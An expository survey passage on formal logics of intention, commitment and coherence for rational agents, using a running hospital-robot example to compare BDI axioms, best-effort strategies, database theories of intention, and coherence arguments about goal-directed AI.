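The agent has to try the intended action, and its surroundings determine whether the attempt succeeds. But the conclusion of Rao and Georgeff's axiom covers all paths, so a robot that intends to take the lift has no branch on which it does anything else. Since they describe branches as the choices open to the agent, the axiom removes choices in just the way Singh objects to. Writing R HAPPENS a in the conclusion would avoid this.

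The axiom also requires intended actions but does not forbid unintended ones. A robot that has not yet formed an intention about its next step may ride the lift for no reason. The axiom becomes a licence condition only with the added requirement that the agent intends a single action at every moment. If its intentions leave two actions open, it cannot act intentionally until it chooses between them. Rao and Georgeff suggest either treating deliberation as an action or letting the agent pick arbitrarily, as Singh's donkey does.

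Even with these additions, the condition can license an action that follows from a poorly chosen intention. A robot that intends to scan first is licensed to scan first, even though the porter may then lock the lift.

### Know-how and success

Singh's constraint on actions leads to the success theorem in *Combining Intentions and Know-How*. Suppose that:

- the agent has the strategy Y;
- p occurs on every path on which Y succeeds, so the agent intends p;
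- the agent knows how to carry out Y.

Then R F p is true, meaning that p will in fact come about. The theorem assumes that the agent acts on its strategy by performing selected actions, and does not revise the strategy while it is working. Singh illustrates what can go wrong otherwise with someone who intends to swim across a river. They may not get across if they walk away from the bank, or if they only know how to cross by a bridge.

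The proof represents an agent's knowledge of how to achieve something as a tree of actions. The tree starts with one action and has a next action for each possible outcome, and every branch ends in success after finitely many steps. Each selected action the agent performs leaves a smaller tree, so the agent eventually reaches the end of a branch and succeeds. If agents drop their intentions when they succeed, an agent that meets the theorem's conditions will eventually drop its intention. Rao and Georgeff assume this about all agents, but it could then be derived for such competent agents.

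However, a selected action need not leave a smaller tree. Suppose there is no porter and the robot's strategy is do(d). If the robot waits for one step, it will still know how to deliver the sample, so the strategy selects waiting by Singh's definition. The same is true at every later step, so the robot can have a strategy, know how to carry it out and perform only selected actions, yet never deliver the sample. Singh's remarks about the donkey rely on its strategy selecting only steps towards the hay, but the strategy also selects standing still for a moment if the hay will still be within reach.

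Strategies with several parts have a similar problem, because selection depends only on the current part. With the porter present, do(d) selects the lift, the ramp and waiting, since the robot can always fall back on the ramp to deliver the sample, but only the lift also guarantees the scan. A designer can correct this by writing the strategy as do(d ∧ s), which selects only the lift at the first step.

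An agent can avoid both problems by choosing one complete plan and following it to the end, instead of asking at every step whether success is still within reach. Khan and Lespérance, in *A Model of Rational Agency for Communicating Agents*, develop a theory of this kind. They consider a plan rational for an agent if it meets three conditions:

- No other plan is strictly better. One plan is at least as good as another if it can achieve the agent's goals in every situation, among those the agent considers possible, in which the other can.
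- At each step the agent knows what to do next, or knows that another agent knows this and intends to do it.
- No smaller part of the plan is itself rational, so the plan contains no unnecessary actions.

The plan "wait, lift, scan" fails the last condition because "lift, scan" is enough. In Khan and Lespérance's own example, an agent wants to open a safe that will explode if anyone dials the wrong combination. The agent does not know the combination, but a second agent does and is willing to help. The rational plan is to ask for the combination, receive it and dial it. Guessing works only in situations where the guess is right.

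The agent adopts a plan by performing a special action, *commit*. It then intends to carry out the plan, and therefore to perform the next step. This explains where the intentions in Rao and Georgeff's axiom come from. Khan and Lespérance prove that an agent that can achieve all its goals will do so if it commits to a rational plan and carries it out. They object to assuming separately that agents do not put things off for ever, because this should follow from the rest of the theory. Their theorem assumes there is no outside interference, so it does not cover a robot that uses a lift a porter may lock.

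### Actions from a plan library

Many BDI programs never compute a way to force success. They take their actions from stored plans, and Yadav and Sardina define what it is to do so rationally:

- A goal is active until the first moment at which it is true.
- A plan φ[α]ψ is *relevant* if its purpose ψ entails an active goal, and *applicable* if its condition φ is also true.
- A trace is a finite record of states and actions. It is rational if, at every step, the agent performs the action of an applicable plan, or does nothing because no plan is applicable.
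- A strategy is rational if it can produce only rational traces.

Yadav and Sardina illustrate this with a game about mining gold. There are three locations in a row, A, B and C. The agent starts at B, where the depot is, a rival starts at A, and the gold is at C. The agent wins by being at the depot with the gold. In one trace the agent goes to C, picks up the gold, returns and drops it. In another it begins by staying at B, although it has an applicable plan. This second trace is not rational, because an agent may idle only if it has nothing to do.

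(The example does not quite fit the definition. The plan for picking up gold has "the gold is at B" as its purpose, which does not entail that the agent is at B too. Strictly, then, this plan is not relevant to winning. A library containing only such plans would require the agent to stand still. The example works if each plan has the whole winning condition as its purpose.)

Suppose the hospital robot has d and s as separate goals. Its library contains the lift and the ramp as plans for d and the scan as a plan for s, and each plan applies if there is enough battery. At the start the robot may take the lift, take the ramp or scan, but it may not wait. The plan condition therefore prevents the idleness that the other conditions allow. It still licenses the ramp, which leaves the robot with 1 unit of battery and no applicable plan for scanning, so it can only stand still. The resulting trace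 still counts as rational. A programmer can prevent this by making the ramp plan require 4 units while the floor is unscanned, but this relies on the programmer to look ahead instead of the robot.

Yadav and Sardina also let a designer rank the goals. An agent then must not act on a goal while it has an applicable plan for a more important one. Neither ranking of delivery and scanning makes the lift the robot's only permitted choice. If delivery ranks higher, the robot may take the lift or the ramp. If scanning ranks higher, it has to scan first and risk losing the lift.

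An agent can also keep acting without making progress. If a robot's lift plan does not account for locks, the robot may retry a locked lift forever, because the plan remains applicable after every failure.

### When nobody can guarantee success

Hardly any action is certain to succeed. Singh remarks in *Combining Intentions and Know-How* that he knows how to drive to work, but only if his car does not break down and the bridge does not collapse. He therefore requires success only under normal conditions, and lets the modeller decide what is normal. This is reasonable for rare events such as a bridge collapse, but it does not help with common obstacles, such as a porter who regularly locks the lift.

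A better approach for such cases is to compare strategies with one another. De Giacomo, Kampik and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management*, apply it to business processes in which several agents, typically AI systems, make decisions. For a goal G, a strategy σ is at least as good as σ′ if:

for every way in which the other agents and the environment may behave, if σ′ achieves G, then σ achieves G.

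A strategy σ is strictly better than σ′ if σ is at least as good as σ′ but σ′ is not at least as good as σ. A strategy is *best-effort* if no available strategy is strictly better. Best-effort strategies exist even when no strategy can guarantee the goal. If some strategy can guarantee the goal, the best-effort strategies are exactly those that do, because any strategy that sometimes fails is strictly worse.

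If the robot has wasted its first step and the lift is still open, the forcing condition no longer licenses any action. Scanning first achieves both jobs only if the porter leaves the lift open during this step and the next. Taking the lift now and then scanning works in all those cases, and also if the porter locks the lift in the next step. Taking the lift is therefore strictly better than scanning first and, by the same reasoning, better than waiting again. Taking the ramp cannot achieve both jobs. Judged from this point on, every best-effort strategy starts with taking the lift.

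If the porter locks the lift in time, no strategy can complete both jobs any more. No strategy is then strictly better than any other, so even waiting for ever counts as best effort. A sensible robot would at least deliver the sample, but the designer has to give it a fallback goal to make it do so.

De Giacomo and colleagues use sets of strategies as "guardrails". An organisation allows each agent one set, such as its best-effort strategies. The agent breaks its guardrail with the first move that leaves no strategy in the set consistent with what has happened. An observer can therefore check the agent's actions as they occur without knowing which allowed strategy it is following. A robot that has taken the lift and then keeps putting off the scan would never be caught, because for any number of waits, some allowed strategy waits that long and then scans. Adding a deadline to the goal would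 solve this.

The main example is a claim for travel expenses. A traveller wants the claim approved and labels it either customer-facing or internal. An expense handler checks the documents for customer-facing claims, with the goal of approving good claims and either rejecting bad ones or sending them back. A manager is free to decide internal claims either way.

The traveller's permitted actions depend on what they can assume about the other agents. If the handler always returns badly documented claims for resubmission and the manager rejects everything, the traveller should never choose the internal route. If each agent instead assumes only that the others also use best-effort strategies, then according to De Giacomo and colleagues, the traveller will label well-documented claims customer-facing and send badly documented ones to the manager, who might still approve them.

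The second half of this conclusion does not seem to follow. Returning a bad claim satisfies the handler's goal just as well as rejecting it, so a best-effort handler may do either. A traveller who sends a bad claim to the handler might get a second chance, possibly where the manager would have said no. Neither route is strictly better, and best effort permits both.

Mutual best effort always has a single largest solution, which one can find by repeatedly removing strategies that are strictly worse than others. This is a technical advantage over requiring each agent to guarantee its goal against the others' allowed strategies, because then there might be no suitable sets of strategies, or several with no obvious way to choose between them. In the worst case, finding the largest solution takes time doubly exponential in the length of the specification.

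### Judging means by experience

So far the robot has had a model of what each action leads to, but real agents often have to go by what has worked before. *A logical analysis of instrumentality judgments* (van Berkel, Lyon and Pascucci, 2022) describes such reasoning with a logic based on the work of the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, who discussed what makes something a good instrument for a purpose. In this logic, the instruments are kinds of action, such as cutting a parcel's tape with a knife, and the purpose is a condition, such as the parcel being open.

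- An action is an *instrument* for φ if it has led to φ for the agent at least once and the agent expects it to do so now.
- It is an *excellent* instrument if, in addition, it has always led to φ.
- It is a *better* instrument than another if it has had a higher rate of success.
- It is a *good* instrument if its record passes some chosen threshold.

The agent's expectation has a simple formula. Let X mean "at the next moment", and let e be true at those next moments that the agent expects might come about. The agent expects a to lead to φ if

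A X((DONE a ∧ e) → φ)

In words, φ holds at every expected next moment that results from doing a. Expectations can be wrong, so these judgments can always be revised. For example, a robot that has never found a lift locked may fully expect the next lift to work.

One can require a minimum number of attempts, because a short record can be misleading. Someone who hits the bullseye with their first dart has a perfect record, so without a minimum, throwing darts would count as an excellent instrument for hitting bullseyes. One can also ignore old attempts, for example by counting only the last hundred throws.

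Unlike the informal definition, the formal one counts a past success only if the action *would have guaranteed* φ, meaning that φ held at every next moment the action could have led to. This excludes a lucky throw, which seems right. But an agent remembers only what happened, not what else could have happened, so it cannot tell from experience alone whether a past success meets the formal definition.

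By the basic definition, waiting can be an instrument for making the sun rise. Van Berkel and colleagues also define an instrument for *producing* φ, which requires φ to be false now and the agent to expect that it might remain false at the next moment. If the robot is certain that the sun is about to rise, waiting is not an instrument for producing the sunrise. Following von Wright, they also distinguish poor instruments, which serve their purpose badly, from bad ones, which may serve it well but have undesirable side effects. A stolen knife is a bad instrument for opening a parcel, and the noisy lift might be a bad one on a ward full of sleeping patients.

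Suppose the lift has worked on 45 of the robot's last 50 attempts and the ramp on all 50. The ramp is then the better instrument for delivering the sample. If the robot always took the best instrument for the current part of its strategy, it would choose the ramp and have too little power left to scan. Van Berkel and colleagues consider single actions, not sequences, so their logic cannot represent the ramp's effect on the later scan. A robot can use its records to estimate what each action will do, but it still has to compare whole courses of action to see that only the lift, though less reliable, leaves enough power for the scan.

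## What makes an agent's beliefs, intentions and choices coherent?

If a robot's battery is too small for it to take the ramp and then scan the floor, intending to do both is a mistake even before the robot moves, though either intention would be fine alone. A coherence condition covers such cases by stating which beliefs and intentions an agent may have together.

### Consistency and means-end coherence

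Bratman's first norm is that an agent's intentions, unlike its desires, should be consistent with one another and with its beliefs, so that the agent could carry out all of them in a world where its beliefs were true. Let p₁, …, pₙ be everything the agent intends to bring about. Then:

I p₁ ∧ … ∧ I pₙ → ¬B ¬E(F p₁ ∧ … ∧ F pₙ)

In words, the agent's beliefs allow for at least one path that includes all of them. The robot violates this norm if it intends both to take the ramp and to scan, since it knows that no path includes both. Cohen and Levesque's agents always satisfy the norm, because the realism condition lets them choose only futures they believe possible.

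The second norm is means-end coherence, which closes intentions under necessary means:

I p ∧ B(r is a necessary means to p) → I r

The formula doesn't represent deadlines. Bratman requires an agent to settle on a means only by the time when the plan would otherwise fail, so someone who intends on Tuesday to fly home on Sunday can wait to decide how to get to the airport.

An agent can satisfy either norm by giving something up. A robot that intends both the ramp and the scan can drop either one, and the norms do not determine which it should drop.

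### A database of dated intentions

In *Logical Theories of Intention and the Database Perspective* (2009), Yoav Shoham treats intentions as entries in a database, similar to appointments in a calendar. A planner adds entries of the form (a, t), meaning "do action a at time t", and the theory ignores how the planner works. A second database holds beliefs. Shoham later developed a calendar application, Timeful.

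Van Zee, Dastani and colleagues (2015), in *Consistency Conditions for Beliefs and Intentions*, list four conditions that Shoham places on the two databases:

- The beliefs are consistent.
- The agent intends at most one action for any moment.
- If the agent intends an action, it believes that the action's effects will come about.
- If the agent intends an action, it does not believe that the action's preconditions will be false.

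The last two conditions treat effects and preconditions differently. A household robot that intends to cook tonight may assume there will be a dinner and plan to lay the table for it. It need not yet believe it will have the ingredients, but it must not believe it won't. Shoham defends this as a good description of how planners work, since they often settle the preconditions last.

The condition on effects causes a problem that Drew McDermott described in 1982. Nell is tied to a railway track, and Dudley plans to rescue her. Once he has the plan, he believes the train will not hit her. He then has no reason to rescue her and drops the plan, so he again believes the train will hit her, and the cycle repeats.

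The usual solution is to keep two sets of beliefs. Strong beliefs concern what is possible or inevitable whatever the agent decides to do. Weak beliefs are everything that follows from the strong beliefs together with the assumption that the agent will carry out its intentions. Van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, write this as follows, where SB is the set of strong beliefs, I the set of intentions, and Cn adds all logical consequences:

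WB(SB, I) = Cn(SB ∪ {do(a, t) : (a, t) ∈ I})

Dudley strongly believes that the train will hit Nell unless he acts, so he keeps his plan. He weakly believes that she will be safe, and can use this belief to plan what they will do afterwards. The hospital robot's strong beliefs describe its tree of possible actions. If it intends the lift at time 0 and the scan at time 1, it weakly believes that its battery will be empty at time 2.

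The strong beliefs must not include predictions that depend on what the agent will do. *AGM-Style Revision of Beliefs and Intentions from a Database Perspective* (van Zee and Doder, 2016) shows that an earlier version of the theory, by Icard, Pacuit and Shoham, fails to exclude such predictions. For example, it lets the robot believe that the sample will still be undelivered at time 1 while intending to take the lift at time 0. The precondition for taking the lift is true, so the robot counts as coherent even though its weak beliefs contradict each other.

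### Why checking each precondition separately fails

Let pre(a, t) mean that the precondition of a is true at time t. Icard and colleagues counted a set of intentions as coherent if the agent considers the following possible:

E(pre(a₁, t₁) ∧ … ∧ pre(aₙ, tₙ))

There must be a single path on which every intended action has its precondition satisfied at the right time. This condition is too weak, because the agent need not perform any of the actions on that path. In van Zee and Doder's example, a researcher intends to attend a workshop at time 0 and a conference at time 1, but has the budget for only one. On a path where the researcher stays at home at time 0, there is enough money for the workshop at time 0 and, because it is not spent, for the conference at time 1. The condition is therefore satisfied, although the researcher cannot attend both.

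The robot's plan to take the ramp at time 0 and scan at time 1 passes the test in the same way. The robot starts with 3 units, and each action needs 2.

| First action | Battery at time 1 | Could take the ramp at time 0 | Could scan at time 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 3 | yes | yes |
| Lift | 2 | yes | yes |
| Ramp | 1 | yes | no |
| Scan | 1 | yes | no |

Both preconditions are true on the paths where the robot first waits or takes the lift, but on those paths it does not take the ramp at time 0. Once it takes the ramp, it can no longer scan.

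Van Zee and Doder repair the condition by giving whole sequences of actions their own preconditions. Let pre(a, b; t) mean that the agent can do a at time t and then b. Two rules connect this to the preconditions of single actions:

pre(a, b; t) → pre(a, t)

pre(a, b; t) ∧ do(a, t) → pre(b, t + 1)

If pre(ramp, scan; 0) were true, then by the second rule the robot could still scan after taking the ramp. But it would have only 1 unit left, which is too little to scan, so pre(ramp, scan; 0) is false. The precondition for the lift followed by the scan is true, because that sequence needs exactly 3 units.

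Intentions may leave gaps. Suppose the robot intends the lift at time 0 and the scan at time 2. It will do something at time 1, so the condition requires that at least one way of filling the gap makes the whole sequence possible:

E(pre(lift, lift, scan; 0) ∨ pre(lift, ramp, scan; 0) ∨ pre(lift, scan, scan; 0) ∨ pre(lift, wait, scan; 0))

The robot has 2 units after the lift and needs both for the scan, so only waiting works. This one possibility is enough, because beliefs and intentions are coherent if the strong beliefs do not rule out the formula as a whole. The formula can become very long, since four actions and a gap of ten steps give 4¹⁰ sequences, more than a million.

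Filling gaps in this way can have unwelcome results. Van Zee and colleagues imagine a household robot, Bobby, that intends to buy food at time 0 and cleaning equipment at time 2 but has money for only one of them. If Bobby could rob a bank at time 1, its intentions are coherent. If robbery is the only way to buy both, Bobby may also weakly believe that it will rob the bank, even though it never intended to and wants to avoid it. They suggest adding a strong belief that Bobby will not rob a bank on any path. This rules out the robbery but represents something Bobby refuses to do as something it cannot do. For the same reason, Singh objected to removing unlicensed actions from an agent's tree.

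Coherence in this sense is close to Bratman's consistency norm but does not cover means-end coherence. The databases contain actions but not the goals those actions serve. If the only action entered for the hospital robot is taking the ramp at time 0, the entry is coherent, even though taking the ramp ruins the robot's chance of scanning the floor. The conflict appears only when the planner also enters a time for the scan. Van Zee and Doder describe adding goals as a natural extension.

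### Coherence when success is uncertain

Requiring only that an agent's intentions could succeed is a weak condition if actions can fail. Motamed, Alechina and colleagues (2024), in *Revising Beliefs and Intentions in Stochastic Environments*, give the example of Theo, who has $5 and intends to go to a concert. A ticket costs $5, and if he goes to the ticket office today, he has at least a 90% chance of getting one. If he stays at home, there is at most a 1% chance that the venue will send him a free ticket. If he also intends to buy a $5 drink tomorrow, he can carry out both intentions only if a free ticket arrives.

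Motamed and colleagues let the designer choose a threshold θ. An agent's beliefs and intentions are θ-coherent if, in at least one environment that fits its beliefs, some policy achieves all its intentions with probability greater than θ. Theo's two intentions are coherent for θ = 0 but not for θ = 0.05, although each is coherent by itself at either threshold. The threshold also affects what he weakly believes. At 0.05, he weakly believes that he will have no money left if he goes to the concert, because the calculation excludes the unlikely free ticket.

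The threshold applies to all of an agent's intentions together, so a long list of intentions can be incoherent even if each one is likely to succeed. If an agent has seven independent tasks, each with a 90% chance of success, its chance of completing all of them is about 48%. With a threshold of 0.5, it could intend any six of them but not all seven. This seems too strict for people, who reasonably make long to-do lists while expecting to miss something. The definition is more lenient towards an agent with no beliefs about its chances, which can be coherent even at a high threshold because its beliefs don't rule out an environment in which it nearly always succeeds.

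### Coherent agents in dynamic preference logic

Dynamic preference logic represents an agent's attitudes by ranking possible worlds, once by how plausible they are and once by how desirable. The agent believes whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds and has as goals whatever is true in all the most desirable ones. Its intentions are a set of plans that it has adopted from its library. Souza, Moreira and Vieira (2019), in *Tractable reasoning about Agent Programming in Dynamic Preference Logic*, call the agent coherent if every adopted plan α satisfies

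B pre(α) ∧ GOAL post(α) ∧ ¬K ¬post(α) ∧ ¬B post(α)

That is, the agent believes it could start the plan now, and the plan's result is a goal that the agent neither knows to be false nor already believes to be true.

Souza and colleagues also give a version for agent programs, in which a plan's result only has to entail one of the agent's goals, and the results of all the adopted plans must be consistent with one another. They say the two versions agree, but the lift plan is a counterexample. Its result is that the robot has delivered the sample and made noise. This entails the goal of delivering the sample, so the program version allows the plan. The first version requires the whole result to be a goal, so it rules the plan out if the robot has no goal about noise and its knowledge does not connect noise with its two jobs.

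Even the program version tests each plan only against the present situation. At the start, the robot has enough power for the ramp and for the scan, considered separately, and the results of the two plans are consistent, so it may adopt both. Souza and colleagues require more confidence in each plan than Shoham does, but they do not check whether the agent can carry out its plans in sequence. The table applies three of the conditions to the robot at the start.

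| Intentions | Separate preconditions | Sequence preconditions | Preference logic (programs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp, then scan | coherent | incoherent | coherent |
| Lift, then scan | coherent | coherent | coherent |
| Lift, then scan, not knowing whether the lift works | coherent | coherent | incoherent |

Sequence preconditions are the best of the three for a robot that has to carry out several plans in order, because only they rule out the ramp followed by the scan.

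### Why should intentions be coherent?

A designer can require an agent to be coherent because incoherent plans waste time and power. Philosophers disagree about whether people have any further reason to be coherent. Suppose someone foolishly intends to swim across a dangerous river and knows they will need a wetsuit. Means-end coherence requires them to intend to get a wetsuit or give up the swim. It would be odd if deciding to swim also gave them a reason to buy a wetsuit, since people could then create reasons for anything just by deciding to do it. Bratman rejects this "bootstrapping" in his 1987 book. Van Zee and colleagues attribute to him the view that an intention gives the agent some reason to act on it, which is hard to reconcile with his rejection of bootstrapping.

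#### Are these norms really about belief?

Cognitivists, including Gilbert Harman and David Velleman, hold that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it. If so, the norms on intention might follow from norms on belief. Suppose I p implies B F p. An agent that intends p and q then believes F p and F q. By the standard logic of belief, it also believes F p ∧ F q, and if its beliefs are consistent, it does not believe that this conjunction is false.

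The argument for means-end coherence has more steps. Suppose the agent intends p and believes that p will not happen without r, and that r will not happen unless the agent intends it. The agent then believes that p will happen, so it believes that r will happen, and so it believes that it intends r. If it does not intend r, it has a false belief about its own intentions.

Bratman objects that such an agent violates no norm of consistency for beliefs. Someone can wrongly believe they have decided to buy the wetsuit, and their beliefs may be fully coherent even though their plan lacks a necessary step. A logician could rule out such mistakes with an axiom that agents are always right about what they intend, but this would assume away the case in dispute.

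Another objection is that people can intend to do something without believing that they will do it. In Bratman's example, someone intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home but knows they are absent-minded and may cycle straight past. A cognitivist can reply that this person intends only to try to stop, but the person would normally say that they intend to stop.

In the database view's version of the cognitivist proposal, an agent weakly believes that it will do what it intends. Van Zee and colleagues prove that coherent agents have consistent weak beliefs, but an agent with consistent weak beliefs may still be incoherent. In their logic, an agent can perform any action whose precondition is true, but the tree may also contain actions whose preconditions are false. An agent can therefore weakly believe, without inconsistency, that it will perform a sequence whose preconditions are not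 satisfied.

(Their example of this does not work. It uses a tree with no path on which Bobby buys both food and equipment, so the belief that Bobby will buy both contradicts the strong beliefs.)

If the tree contains only sequences the agent can perform, the two notions coincide. Motamed and colleagues define preconditions this way, and in their theory coherence is equivalent to the consistency of weak beliefs. The cognitivist account of consistency therefore works for agents that assume they will succeed. It does not explain means-end coherence, which neither theory includes.

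#### Are there any such norms?

In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* (2005), Joseph Raz denies that adopting an end gives anyone a reason to take the means to it. Whatever makes the end worth pursuing also supports the means, and if nothing does, there is no reason for the means either. A person who has an end but does nothing about it may be forgetful or weak-willed, which Raz considers a failure in how the person functions, not a violation of a separate requirement to be coherent.

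Niko Kolodny argues in *The Myth of Practical Consistency* (2008) that when two intentions conflict, the agent's reasons fail to support at least one of them. An agent that responded correctly to its reasons would therefore have consistent intentions without following any rule of consistency. Kolodny's account explains why coherence seems important without treating it as valuable for its own sake, and why a consistent plan to do something terrible is no better than an inconsistent one.

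Ties are harder for this view. The robot can do both jobs by taking the lift first or by scanning first, and if nobody interferes, the two orders are equally good. Suppose it intends to take the lift at time 0 and also to scan at time 0. It has sufficient reason for each intention, so Kolodny must explain what is wrong with having both. He can answer that once the robot intends to take the lift first, the intention to scan first is pointless because the robot will not carry it out. But by the same argument, the intention to scan first makes the intention to take the lift first pointless. The argument therefore shows that the robot should not have both intentions, but not that either one lacks support. This is very close to the norm of consistency that Kolodny wanted to explain away.

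Bratman first defended the norms as useful, because agents with limited time do better if they generally keep their plans coherent. This supports a general habit but does not explain what is wrong with an incoherent plan that does no harm. In later work, including *Intention, Practical Rationality, and Self-Governance* (2009), he appeals to self-governance. A person governs their own life only if there is a fact about where they stand on a practical question, and there is no such fact about someone who intends both to go and to stay. Anyone who has a reason to govern themselves, and is able to, therefore also has a reason to be coherent.

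The self-governance account handles ties better than Kolodny's view because it locates the fault in the combination of intentions. But it applies only to agents that can govern themselves and have a reason to do so, which probably leaves out the hospital robot. It is also not obvious that a small inconsistency, such as one about which shop to visit first, makes a person less self-governing in a way that matters. Usefulness remains the more convincing reason for coherence in simple agents and trivial plans, even if it does not cover every case.

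### Choices that avoid a sure loss

Decision theorists use "coherence" for a property of choices. Suppose a traveller prefers a window seat to an aisle seat, an aisle seat to a middle seat, and a middle seat to a window seat, and will pay £1 for each improvement. Starting at the window, the traveller pays to move to the middle, then to the aisle, and then back to the window. After three swaps they have the same seat and £3 less, so they would certainly have done better by refusing to trade.

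Arguments of this kind support the theory of expected utility. The utility of an outcome is a number representing how much the agent values it. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. One axiom requires preferences to be transitive, which the traveller's are not, and another requires the agent to be able to compare any two options.

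Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) responds to an argument about advanced AI based on this theory. A very intelligent system would avoid any losses that people could notice, so it would look to them like an expected-utility maximiser. Many people conclude that it would pursue goals and be dangerous if those goals were even slightly wrong.

Shah replies that anything an agent does maximises some utility function. Let π be the agent's policy, which gives its action after every possible history h. Define

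U(h, a) = 1 if π(h) = a, and 0 otherwise.

The agent gets 1 at every step by following π and would get less by doing anything else. The construction works for a robot that only twitches. Nobody can exploit this robot with a series of bad trades, and it does not seem to have preferences to exploit. It is therefore coherent in the decision theorist's sense, although it pursues no goal. Shah's other examples are an agent that always picks the action beginning with the letter A and one that follows a list of randomly chosen actions.

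Suppose the hospital robot is a version of the alphabetical agent, always performing the first action in alphabetical order for which it has enough power. It takes the lift three times and then waits forever. It delivers the sample on its first ride, but it would have taken the same actions if there had been no sample.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem still constrains gambles, and it constrains choices more if utilities attach to momentary states of the world instead of whole histories. Suppose the alphabetical robot adds up the utilities of the states it passes through. After the first ride it could have emptied its battery at once by taking the ramp, so having 1 unit must be at least as good for it as having none. After the second ride it could have kept its last unit by waiting, so having none must be at least as good as having 1. The robot can therefore be maximising such a utility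 function only if it is indifferent between the two, in which case its third ride gains it nothing. But Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system's utilities attach only to states.

Shah argues that a twitching robot could still be intelligent, because a system could contain an accurate model of the world and know how to bring about various outcomes without using this knowledge when it acts. If "intelligent" means "good at achieving goals", then intelligence does imply goals, but only by definition. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but this is a fact about builders and does not follow from coherence. He also expects an agent that explicitly stores and maximises a utility function to be goal-directed in most cases, since the function would have to be fairly simple. The function U above is as complicated as the policy it describes, so anyone inferring a goal from behaviour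 needs a similar limit on complexity.

A 2021 reply states its thesis in its title, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Such a force might arise because an agent that pursues its goals inconsistently loses things it wants. If it notices this and can change itself, it has a reason to become more consistent, and after many such changes it may pursue its goals very effectively. This seems the best reply to Shah, because people mostly build systems to achieve something. It does not refute his argument, however, because it starts with an agent that already has goals. The twitching robot loses nothing it wants, so it has no reason to change.

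Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) questions the earlier step that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid a sure loss. An agent may be unable to compare some options. Suppose the robot has no preference between delivering quietly by the ramp and doing both jobs noisily, but prefers taking the ramp now to taking it one step later. It might swap its plan to take the ramp now for the noisy plan, then swap that for taking the ramp later, which is worse than its original plan. Thornley proposes that the agent should never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. This rule forbids the second swap without requiring the robot to rank all its options. A robot that keeps its current plan until it finds one it prefers would not even make the first swap. Stable intentions of the kind Bratman describes can thus protect an agent from a sure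 loss when its preferences are incomplete.

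## When may an agent drop or change a goal?

An agent must be able to drop objectives that have become impossible or that nobody wants any more, but if it gives up too easily, it will finish nothing. Rao and Georgeff formulate three commitment rules, which differ in how readily they let an agent drop an intention.

### Three commitment rules

The formula p W q, read "p unless q", means that p stays true until q becomes true, or forever if q never does. The rules apply to intentions of the form INTEND(A F φ), in which the agent intends that φ will certainly come about.

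- Blind commitment: the agent keeps its intention until it believes it has succeeded.

  INTEND(A F φ) → A(INTEND(A F φ) W BEL φ)

- Single-minded commitment: the agent may also drop its intention when it no longer believes that success is possible.

  INTEND(A F φ) → A(INTEND(A F φ) W (BEL φ ∨ ¬BEL(E F φ)))

- Open-minded commitment: the agent may also drop its intention when success is no longer one of its goals.

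  INTEND(A F φ) → A(INTEND(A F φ) W (BEL φ ∨ ¬GOAL(E F φ)))

An agent can also mix the rules. Rao and Georgeff find one mixture particularly interesting, in which the agent is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. It can change its goals but does not reconsider the means it has chosen.

They combine each rule with their other axioms, including the axiom that an agent inevitably drops each intention at some time. They prove under what conditions an agent that intends A F φ will inevitably come to believe φ.

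| Rule | Further condition |
|---|---|
| Blind | none |
| Single-minded | It believes E F φ until it believes φ |
| Open-minded | It has E F φ as a goal until it believes φ |

For the blind agent, the rule allows only paths on which the agent comes to believe φ or keeps its intention for ever. The axiom about dropping intentions excludes keeping it for ever, so the agent must eventually believe φ. If the agent's beliefs are also true, φ comes about.

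Rao and Georgeff are not satisfied with this, because an agent has no control over the further conditions. Whether success remains possible depends partly on the world. Another theorem therefore puts conditions on what the agent does. A single-minded agent that intends A F φ will come to believe φ if two things hold at every moment:

- The agent intends some single action, and therefore performs it.
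- If the agent believes that φ can still come about after this action, it still believes so once it has acted.

An agent that knows this theorem also knows that its success depends on carrying out its intended actions. Rao and Georgeff conclude that Dudley has no reason to drop his plan to rescue Nell just because he expects it to work.

The theorem needs a small correction, because the belief has to survive on every branch after the action. Rao and Georgeff have in mind a world free of surprises, but their formula requires the belief to survive only on *some* branch. Suppose the robot's scanner may break for good during the scan. The robot keeps its belief on the branch where the scanner works, so the condition holds. On the branch where it breaks, the robot realises that it can never scan the floor and drops the intention, as the single-minded rule allows. It then waits for ever and never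 comes to believe that it has scanned the floor.

### Goals that depend on a reason

Cohen and Levesque build the commitment rule into the goal itself. Their persistent goal, which an agent keeps until it believes the goal achieved or impossible, has a variant that the agent holds relative to a reason q:

PRGOAL(p, q) = AGOAL p ∧ BEFORE(B p ∨ B G ¬p ∨ B ¬q, ¬PREF LATER p)

The agent may now also drop p once it believes that q is false. For example, a robot might have the goal of delivering a sample, relative to the condition that the doctor still wants a test. If the doctor cancels the test, the robot may drop the goal even though it could still make the delivery.

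Cohen and Levesque call commitment without such a reason "fanatical". According to Rao and Georgeff, a fanatical agent corresponds to a single-minded agent whose beliefs are true, and an agent with relativised goals corresponds to an open-minded one whose beliefs are true. The second match is loose, because a relativised goal specifies the reason that would release the agent, whereas the open-minded rule does not explain why the agent's goals change.

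### When the lift is locked

Suppose the robot intends to deliver the sample and scan the floor. Before its first step, it learns that the porter has locked the lift for the day. Without the lift, it has enough battery for only one of the two jobs.

| Robot | On learning of the lock | First step | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Keeps the intention to do both jobs | Tries the lift, stays where it is | Tries again, for ever |
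| Single-minded about the two jobs as a pair | Drops the pair | Ramp, scan or wait | Whatever it likes |
| Single-minded about each job | Has to keep both | None that fits the axioms | |
| Open-minded, gives up the scan | Keeps the delivery | Ramp, leaving 1 unit | Waits |
| Wants the scan only if the lift is open | May drop the scan, keeps the delivery | Ramp, leaving 1 unit | Waits |

The blind robot behaves as the informal description suggests, but Rao and Georgeff's axioms exclude it. Under strong realism, an agent that intends A F(d ∧ s) also believes E F(d ∧ s), so a blind robot would have to keep believing that it could do both jobs, whatever the porter told it. By the theorem above, it would eventually believe that it had done them.

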